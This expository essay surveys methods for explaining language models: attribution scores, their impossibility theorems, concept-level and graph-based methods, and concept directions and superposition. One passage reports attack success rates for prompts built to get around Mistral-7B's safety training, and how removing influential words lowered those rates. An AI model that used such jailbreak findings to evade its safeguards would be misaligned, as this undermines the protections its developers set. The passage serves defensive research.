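# Explaining general-purpose language models by their concepts and the connections between them

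## How a language model computes and what an explanation of it must say

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with a design called the transformer. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a widening gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Explainability research, also known as interpretability research, tries to close that gap.

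Most explanation tools assign each part of the input a number for how much it counted. A more demanding kind of explanation identifies the concepts a model represents internally and shows how one leads to another. It is an open question whether anyone can explain a general-purpose language model this way, and how one would check the explanation.

Two research traditions, explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability, are relevant to this question. Explainable AI developed around classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few categories. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched a four-year program under that name in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that it was meant to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation. The standard tool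 for image classifiers at the time was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Mechanistic interpretability began partly as a reaction against such maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of "circuits", groups of parts inside a network that do a job together, from saliency methods, which were drawing growing skepticism. This work moved from image models to language models in 2021. By then, researchers in language processing had been examining the insides of networks for about five years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newcomers often reinvented the earlier researchers' methods and repeated their arguments.

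### One forward pass

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly continued with "Austin". Producing that word takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all of the model's layers.

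A language model processes and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. It first splits the input into tokens, then converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers fixed for that token during training. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector for "Dallas" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

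The rest of the computation adds to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since all the layers exchange information through it. Each layer reads from the stream and adds a result back in twice, first using attention and then using a component called an MLP. The numbers a model computes as it runs are called activations, and the value of the stream at one layer and position is an example.

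Attention moves information from one token position to another. It works through several attention heads side by side. For each receiving position $t$, a head computes a weight $A_{t,t'}$ for every position $t'$ it could draw on, and these weights sum to 1. (In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.) The head then adds this to the stream at position $t$:

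$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'} \, W_V h_{t'}$$

Here $h_{t'}$ is the stream at the sending position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are tables of numbers, set in training, that determine what information the head takes from that position and in what form it arrives. Suppose a head working at the last word of the prompt, "is", gives a weight of 0.8 to "Dallas" and 0.2 to "capital". It then adds to the stream at "is" 0.8 times what it took from "Dallas" plus 0.2 times what it took from "capital". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from and what information it takes are separate matters, so we can know that a head attends to "Dallas" without knowing what it took from there.

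The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately:

$$\Delta h_t = W_2 \, \sigma(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2$$

The table $W_1$ maps the vector to a larger set of units, the neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear rule, which in the original transformer sets negative values to zero. $W_2$ turns the result back into a vector of the stream's size, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. Barez and colleagues summarize the rough division that researchers have found: attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. If the model has a step from Dallas to Texas, the MLPs at the word "Dallas" would be a natural place to look for it.

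After $L$ layers (GPT-3, a well-known model from 2020, has 96) the stream at a position equals its starting vector plus every addition along the way. Leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of attention and of the MLP in layer $\ell$. One last table converts the final vector at the last position into a score, the logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities, so that a lead of 3 in logit makes one token about twenty times as likely as another. The program picks a token, here "Austin", appends it to the text and runs the whole pass again for the next one.

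Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with all its layers removed. It could base its guess only on the current token, so at best it would reproduce statistics about which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". On the Dallas prompt, its guess would depend only on "is". Whatever makes the real model favor Austin over Sacramento must therefore reach the last position through attention. It could arrive as information about Dallas, as information about Texas, or as the answer itself.

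Anyone who runs the model can print all these numbers, but the numbers have no labels. The residual stream also has no natural axes. If we rotated it, along with every table that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect the five-hundredth number in the vector to mean anything by itself.

### Two routes to Austin

A person would probably answer the prompt in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether the model does the same or takes a shortcut, perhaps because its training data contained a similar sentence and it memorized the ending. If the model takes two steps, some layer must add something that stands for Texas to the stream, and later layers must combine this with "capital" to raise the logit of "Austin". If it takes the shortcut, "Dallas" and "capital" together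 raise that logit without the model using anything that stands for Texas.

Both routes produce the same output word. To tell them apart, we could replace the model's internal representation of Texas with its representation of California partway through the computation. A deliberate change to an internal state is called an intervention. The answer should change to Sacramento if the model relies on the two-step route, but not if it relies on the shortcut. The model can also use both routes at once, because contributions to the stream add up, and Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both on this prompt.

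A model might also represent Texas as a by-product of reading the word "Dallas" but produce the answer through the shortcut alone. So we need to find out both whether the model represents Texas before answering and whether that representation leads to "Austin".

### Which words, which concepts, which connections

People use the word "explanation" for three answers to the question of why the model wrote "Austin". One answer lists the words that mattered. An attribution score measures how much part of the input contributed to the output, and on this prompt we would expect high scores for "Dallas" and "capital". Those scores would be equally consistent with the two-step route and the shortcut. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods generally identify influential inputs without showing how the model processes them.

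Another answer lists the concepts that the model represented. To look for Texas, a researcher could collect activations from many sentences about cities and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the state from the activation alone. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the state, but later layers may not use it. For this reason, *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which divides explanation methods in much the same way, calls concept-based methods typically correlational.

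The remaining answer is that the representations of Texas and of a capital together raised the score of "Austin". This is a causal claim, and observation alone cannot establish it. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions.

Researchers disagree about how much of the causal path from input to output an explanation must cover. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some call an explanation mechanistic only if it covers the whole path. Their example is induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeating sequence. Given "ABABA", these heads find what followed earlier cases of "A", which favors "B". On the strict view, this explanation is incomplete because it omits how the model recognized a repeating pattern. By that standard, "Texas led to Austin" is also incomplete, even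 if the connection is real, until someone explains how "Dallas" led to Texas. The strict definition would exclude most of the early work in the field, and it has not caught on.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Anyone who knows some American geography can explain the answer without looking at the model: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. This explanation might correctly describe what the model computed, but the fact that it is convincing is no evidence that it does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

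A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer, so it needs to be checked like any other explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got there, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers traced the internal computation and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, from what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The two results combined to give 95. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add by a different process, so nothing forces its explanation to match its computation.

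Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because it encourages the judge to trust it without good reason. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading and rating explanations, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

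Evidence that an explanation helps its users does not show that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

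Comparing outputs may not reveal whether two models reason in the same way. Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they do, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, who do not endorse the assumption. It is doubtful because a model that uses Texas as an intermediate step and a model that has memorized the answer agree on the Dallas prompt, and could agree on many others.

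They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so every method will eventually fail a strict standard. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose on a given range of inputs. This seems right for the Dallas case. An account that gives the route through Texas but omits a parallel shortcut is partly faithful, and how much the omission matters depends on how much the shortcut contributes to the answer.

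### What "general-purpose" changes

A bank's loan classifier has two outputs, approve and decline. Its inputs are facts such as income, debts and payment history, and a loan officer could list the relevant concepts on a single page before ever seeing the model. An explanation only has to report which of those concepts affected the decision, and in which direction. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Transparent AI* that explanation methods tend to be more faithful and easier to understand on older models like this, which have simpler inputs and shorter contexts, and that the same methods often transfer poorly to language models.

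A language model can output any token in its vocabulary, and the concepts that affect its output might include anything people write about, so nobody can list them all in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found that the internal unit from the addition example, which adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. It arrived at 1995 in effect by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced that unit with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An expert listing the concepts relevant to academic references would be unlikely to include "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Part of explaining a general-purpose model is therefore discovering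 which concepts it uses, including ones that nobody thought to list.

"Austin" is a convenient example because the model produces the whole answer in one forward pass. A typical reply runs to hundreds of tokens, each computed in its own pass and dependent on the tokens before it. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and it remains hard to summarize the computation behind behavior that spans many tokens.

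Attribution methods, which score inputs, have a related difficulty. Chaduvula and colleagues tested them on an ordinary classification task and on agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use other software along the way. The methods ranked the inputs consistently on the classification task. For the agents, the methods could show which general traits, such as recovering from errors, tended to accompany success, but they did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular failed run.

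## Attribution scores: what they measure and what they cannot show

To compute an attribution score, we need a number to explain, such as the logit of "Austin", and usually a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image as the baseline for image models and all-zero word vectors for text models. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the number at the actual input, $f(x')$ is the number at the baseline, and $x_i$ is one part of the input.

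### Gradients, paths and orderings

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the contribution of an input is its weight times its value. Gradient times input extends this idea to neural networks by using the slope of the output in place of the weight:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope correctly predicts the effect of very small changes, but a model's output can rise with an input and then level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

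Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called completeness. In practice, computing the average takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

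Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Starting from the baseline, we put the parts of the real input back one at a time and record how much the output changes as each one arrives. A part's score is its average change over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, then

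$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Shapley values are complete too. A part gets a score of zero if it never changes the output, and two parts with interchangeable roles get the same score. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates these values.

Methods with good guarantees can still give different results. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that we can replace an absent input with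 a reference value, or average over the values it would probably have, given the inputs that are present. These choices generally lead to different Shapley values unless the inputs are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence are not independent. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

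### Same scores, different machines

Two simple hypothetical machines each read a prompt and output a number that represents support for "Austin". Machine A outputs 4 if the prompt contains both "capital" and "Dallas", and 0 otherwise. Machine B adds 2 for each of these words that the prompt contains.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "capital" only | 0 | 2 |
| "Dallas" only | 0 | 2 |
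| Both words | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values with both present | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Drop when either word is deleted | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction | 4 | 0 |

For Machine A, if "capital" comes first, it adds nothing, and "Dallas" then adds 4. In the other order, "Dallas" adds nothing and "capital" adds 4, so each word adds 2 on average. For Machine B, each word adds 2 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore the same for a machine that combines the two words and one that counts them. Integrated gradients also assigns 2 to each word in both machines if we write them as $4x_1x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

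We can fix this problem within the scoring approach by computing an interaction score, which is the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither. It is 4 for Machine A and 0 for Machine B. Computing all the interactions is difficult for long texts because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. *SPEX* (2025) and its more efficient successor *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimate them by assuming that only a few matter. On sentiment classification with inputs of 256 to 512 units, about 200 terms were often enough to approximate the model's behavior almost as well as a much larger set. That is far fewer than $2^{256}$, but still a lot for a person to read.

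### Same answers, different machines

Suppose two machines give the same answer to every possible input, but one gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas", and the other uses a table that lists "Austin" next to "Dallas".

A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot tell these machines apart. Both machines return the same answer to every prompt, so the method has the same data in both cases and must produce the same explanation, even if it computes interaction scores.

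Many researchers consider it a virtue for attribution scores to depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require this under the name implementation invariance, meaning that any two networks with the same outputs on all inputs must get identical scores. They reason that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so details of the implementation should not affect it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that scores must then ignore every aspect of how the model is built. That excludes the information we want, which is how the model gets from input to output. Integrated gradients satisfies the requirement even though computing gradients normally takes access to the model's internals, so a method can use the internals without revealing how the model reached its output.

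Some older methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backward through the network layer by layer and can give different scores to equivalent networks. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect. Even if such a method scored "Dallas" differently on our two machines, the score would still be for a word in the prompt, and we could not tell from it that one machine had used Texas.

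Two real models rarely give the same answer on every input, so testing their behavior can provide some evidence about the route each takes to an answer. We could write a story that places Dallas in an invented state with its own capital, and check whether the model answers with that capital. A fixed table that maps Dallas to Austin could not produce the new answer. But we would have to guess in advance which inputs would make the two mechanisms give different answers, and a correct answer to the story would not show which route the model takes on the ordinary prompt.

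### The impossibility theorems

Attribution scores can also fail at the more modest task of predicting how the output would change if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider someone who knows a feature's attribution score and wants to infer how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

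Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes under consideration. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the ways the person wants to distinguish and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last assumption.

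A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1. One model rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value, and keeps rising. Another climbs to 2 at the halfway point, then falls, passing through 1 at the current value. Completeness forces the score to be $1 - 0 = 1$ for both, yet raising the feature a little raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible: for any score and any local behavior, some model in the class has both. It follows that for any rule that uses only the scores to choose between two behaviors,

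$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates on models with one behavior and with the other, each taken over the worst case. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off.

To test whether the bad models in the worst-case theorem arise in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They then compared the attribution scores with the effects of actually changing the features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and some other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

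The theorem has exceptions. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behavior of a linear model, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Another option is to skip the scores and query the model repeatedly about the specific question. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model is sensitive to a watermark that covers ten pixels. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features can succeed where scoring them separately fails.

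The theorems apply less directly to methods that delete words from a prompt, since each word can only be present or absent. They are still a reason to interpret the scores these methods produce cautiously. A high deletion score for "Dallas" shows that the answer depends on the word being there, but not what the model would output if the word were "Chicago" or "Houston".

A score can also be right about the model and still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical association with the thing being predicted. Suppose a model estimates the outdoor temperature from a sensor that also picks up heat from the room, and corrects for that heat using an indoor thermometer. The indoor reading may be unrelated to the outdoor temperature, but the correction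 depends on it. A high score for that reading would be right about the model, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that warm rooms predict warm days.

### From one number to a page of text

Scoring is harder for language models than for classifiers, which already output a number. A language model outputs text, so someone has to choose a number to represent the response. They also have to decide whether to score tokens, phrases or whole sentences. Each altered prompt requires another run of the model, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a long document.

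Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, address these problems with a method called MExGen. If the model reports its probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original response $y$, which has $\ell$ tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model returns only text, MExGen instead measures how similar the new response is to the original. This choice substantially affects the scores. For a small summarization model, scores based on log probability had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores based on five measures of text similarity.

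MExGen first scores large units, such as sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. This keeps the units readable and limits the number of runs. In the simplest version, a unit's score is the drop in $S$ when it is deleted. Another version deletes a few units at a time and fits a linear model to the results, using perhaps five or ten runs per unit.

To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the response changed. On question answering with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the versions of MExGen scored between 54.9 and 57.0, compared with 38.5 for an existing version of SHAP. MExGen did better on seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Simply deleting one unit at a time worked nearly as well as the more elaborate versions.

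They also asked the models themselves to rank the parts of the input. On one set of news articles, the small model Granite 3.3 scored 9.5 with its own rankings and 18.9 with MExGen's. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, which scored 13.5 with its own rankings and 14.1 with MExGen's on another set.

These results show that MExGen is good at finding text whose deletion changes the response. Finding such text is less than explaining the response, and it is close to what the scores already measure. Sundararajan and colleagues had also warned earlier that, in such tests, a model may react badly to a damaged input simply because it never saw anything like it in training.

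Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deleting anything. They compare the probability of the response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $\mu$ could be anything:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability at that position. If knowing the token doubles the probability of the response, the score is $\log 2$. Shilpika and colleagues say they make no claims with their method about how the model represents knowledge or makes decisions.

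### Calling words and sentences "concepts"

Some recent methods describe what they score as concepts. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduce one called ConceptX. It picks out the content words of a prompt, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large database of words and their relationships. It then samples combinations of these words in the manner of Shapley values. The words outside a combination are either deleted or replaced, with a neutral word or an antonym, so that the sentence stays grammatical. The value of a combination is how close in meaning the model's new response is to a target text:

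$$v(S) = \cos\big(\text{Emb}(f(S)), \text{Emb}(t)\big)$$

Here $f(S)$ is the response to the altered prompt, $t$ is the target, and Emb turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. The target can be the original response or a quality such as "harmful".

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tended to draw stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases, while TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. They also used the scores to defend the model Mistral-7B against prompts designed to get around its safety training. These attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time with no defense. Removing the word that ConceptX ranked highest cut this to 24.2%, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP's choice and 38.3% for a random word. But asking GPT-4o mini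 to pick the word worked slightly better, at 23.3%, and so did adding a reminder to behave responsibly, at 22.3%. ConceptX can miss words such as "not", which may explain why TokenSHAP did better at changing the sentiment of movie reviews for one of the models.

ConceptX finds influential concepts, but only among the words that the user typed. On the Dallas prompt, it could score "capital", "state" and "Dallas". It could not score "Texas", which is not in the prompt, even if the model uses Texas to reach its answer.

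Using larger units does not change this. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) define each sentence as a concept, on the grounds that a sentence expresses a complete thought. They train one network to recognize which responses go with which prompts for a given model, then use it to train another that picks out the influential sentences. The Dallas prompt is a single sentence, so we could learn at most that the sentence mattered.

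### A graph whose nodes are words

Many methods score only the direct influence of the prompt on the final answer, even when the model writes out several steps first and the answer depends on them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to fix this with a framework called CAGE. For each token or sentence the model generates, CAGE uses an existing method to score the influence of all earlier text, including the model's own. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. The results form a graph with arrows from earlier to later text.

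Suppose the model writes "Texas" and then "Austin". Of the influence on "Texas", 0.9 comes from "Dallas" and 0.1 from "capital". Of the influence on "Austin", 0.5 comes from "Texas", 0.4 from "capital" and 0.1 from "Dallas". If we count only direct influence, "Dallas" seems to matter little. CAGE adds the influence that passes through "Texas", so the total for "Dallas" is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$, and the total for "capital" is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. For a whole response, with the direct influences in a matrix $A$, the totals are

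$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where each power of $A$ covers paths with one more step.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used math problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved on direct scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by up to 134%, but the best average result was only 0.635. CAGE also did better in all 80 comparisons in the main deletion tests.

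The method discards negative scores, which removes any record of text that made the answer less likely. It also scales the scores to sum to 1, which shows how the influence was divided but not how large it was. As a result, a word the model would have written anyway still has a full set of arrows pointing to it.

The name "attribution graph" can also mislead, because other researchers use it for graphs of features inside a model. Every node in a CAGE graph is a piece of visible text, and Walker and Ewetz say that CAGE does not directly interpret the model's internal computation. If the model writes "Texas" before answering, CAGE can estimate how much that word affected the answer. If the model answers "Austin" immediately, the graph contains only arrows from the prompt, and CAGE gives the same result as ordinary scoring.

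### Where scores are the right tool

Some questions about a model can be answered without knowing what happens inside it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate MExGen with a short passage about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. Given the full passage, the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. When the sentence that mentions Houston is removed, it answers that the context doesn't contain this information. This is good evidence that the model relied on the passage rather than on memory. A lawyer checking a contract summary, or a doctor checking an answer drawn from a medical record, often only needs to know whether the model relied on the document.

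Deleting one passage at a time can mislead when two passages contain the same fact. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero, even though removing both would change it. Shapley values would divide the credit equally between them. Anyone who uses scores to check sources therefore needs to test combinations of passages, at least when they overlap.

Scores also take relatively little compute. Deleting each of 20 passages in turn takes 20 extra runs of the model. The method that Rezaee and colleagues propose takes no extra runs once it is trained for a particular model, though they describe its results as observational, not causal. Most of these methods need no access to the model's internals, so they work on commercial models that return only text.

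This allows someone other than the developer to do the checking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that a developer could choose the altered prompts to conceal bad behavior, and that such concealment is harder if an outside party chooses them. They recommend giving that party a large query budget so it can examine the model thoroughly.

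## What counts as a concept inside a model

Attribution methods can score only the words in the prompt, so they can't show whether the model represents Texas, which the Dallas prompt doesn't mention. To find out, we have to look at the model's activations, which are unlabeled numbers, and decide what pattern in them would count as the concept of Texas.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of pattern that could count as a concept. The first is a direction in activation space, so the further an activation extends in the Texas direction, the more of that concept it contains. The second is a feature in a learned dictionary, a long list of directions that an algorithm compiles from a model's activations without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. The third is a region or a curve, in which case activations about Texas would gather in one area, perhaps close to those about Oklahoma. Under any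 of these definitions, finding a concept does not show that the model uses it.

### Concepts as directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the popularity of directions partly to a 2013 finding about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction stands for gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the activations of language models. It treats an activation $h$ as a sum of concept vectors:

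$$h = \sum_i s_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, and $s_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a similar formula without the strengths.) To read a concept, we take the dot product of $v_i$ and $h$, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that the hypothesis combines two claims: that the model stores concepts as a sum like this one, and that a simple linear readout can recover them.

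It is less clear what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. If a researcher fails to find a direction for irony, a defender can always reply that the researcher defined irony badly or looked at the wrong layer. The survey therefore argues that the usual version is probably not falsifiable, and recommends that anyone making such a claim specify the model, the location inside it, the definition of the concept and the test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in when two representations count as the same.

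### More concepts than dimensions

Vectors with 5,000 entries can point in at most 5,000 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but people write about far more than 5,000 things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores how a network could use superposition, which means storing more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts in a plane, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

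$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two concept directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. If we turn on one concept at strength 1, we read 1 for that concept and −0.5 for each of the others.

| Concepts turned on | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
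| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The toy model sets negative readings to zero, so it recovers a single active concept perfectly. With two active concepts, it recovers both at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out and nothing is left. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. That condition plausibly holds for language, since any given concept, such as Texas, is irrelevant to most sentences.

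The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, the first neuron has the value 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, and the second responds to concepts 2 and 3 with opposite signs. Neither neuron represents just one concept. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and find them in many real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites this as evidence that superposition occurs in real networks too, but describes it as much less certain that they have the same neat geometry.

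A network may also drop some concepts. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies toy networks in which every concept matters equally. If such a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and under some conditions it represents some concepts with overlapping directions and leaves out the rest. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of concepts can in principle grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

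Concept vectors from a real model overlap more than random directions would. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose residual stream has 5,376 entries. The cosine between two of these vectors averaged 0.03, where 0 is a right angle, but the standard deviation was 0.28, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in that many dimensions. Many pairs must therefore overlap substantially, presumably partly because their meanings are related.

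### Reading a concept and using it

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for prompts that involve the concept and subtract the average for prompts that do not. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) calls this the mean difference:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The bars stand for averages over the two sets of activations. Another way to find the direction is to train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues at Google applied this idea to image models in a method called TCAV. They trained a classifier to separate activations for, say, striped images from those for random images. They then measured how often a small step in the "striped" direction raised the model's score for "zebra".

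A probe's high accuracy can be misleading whether or not the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that a probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common a word is, because the two are correlated, and that a powerful enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

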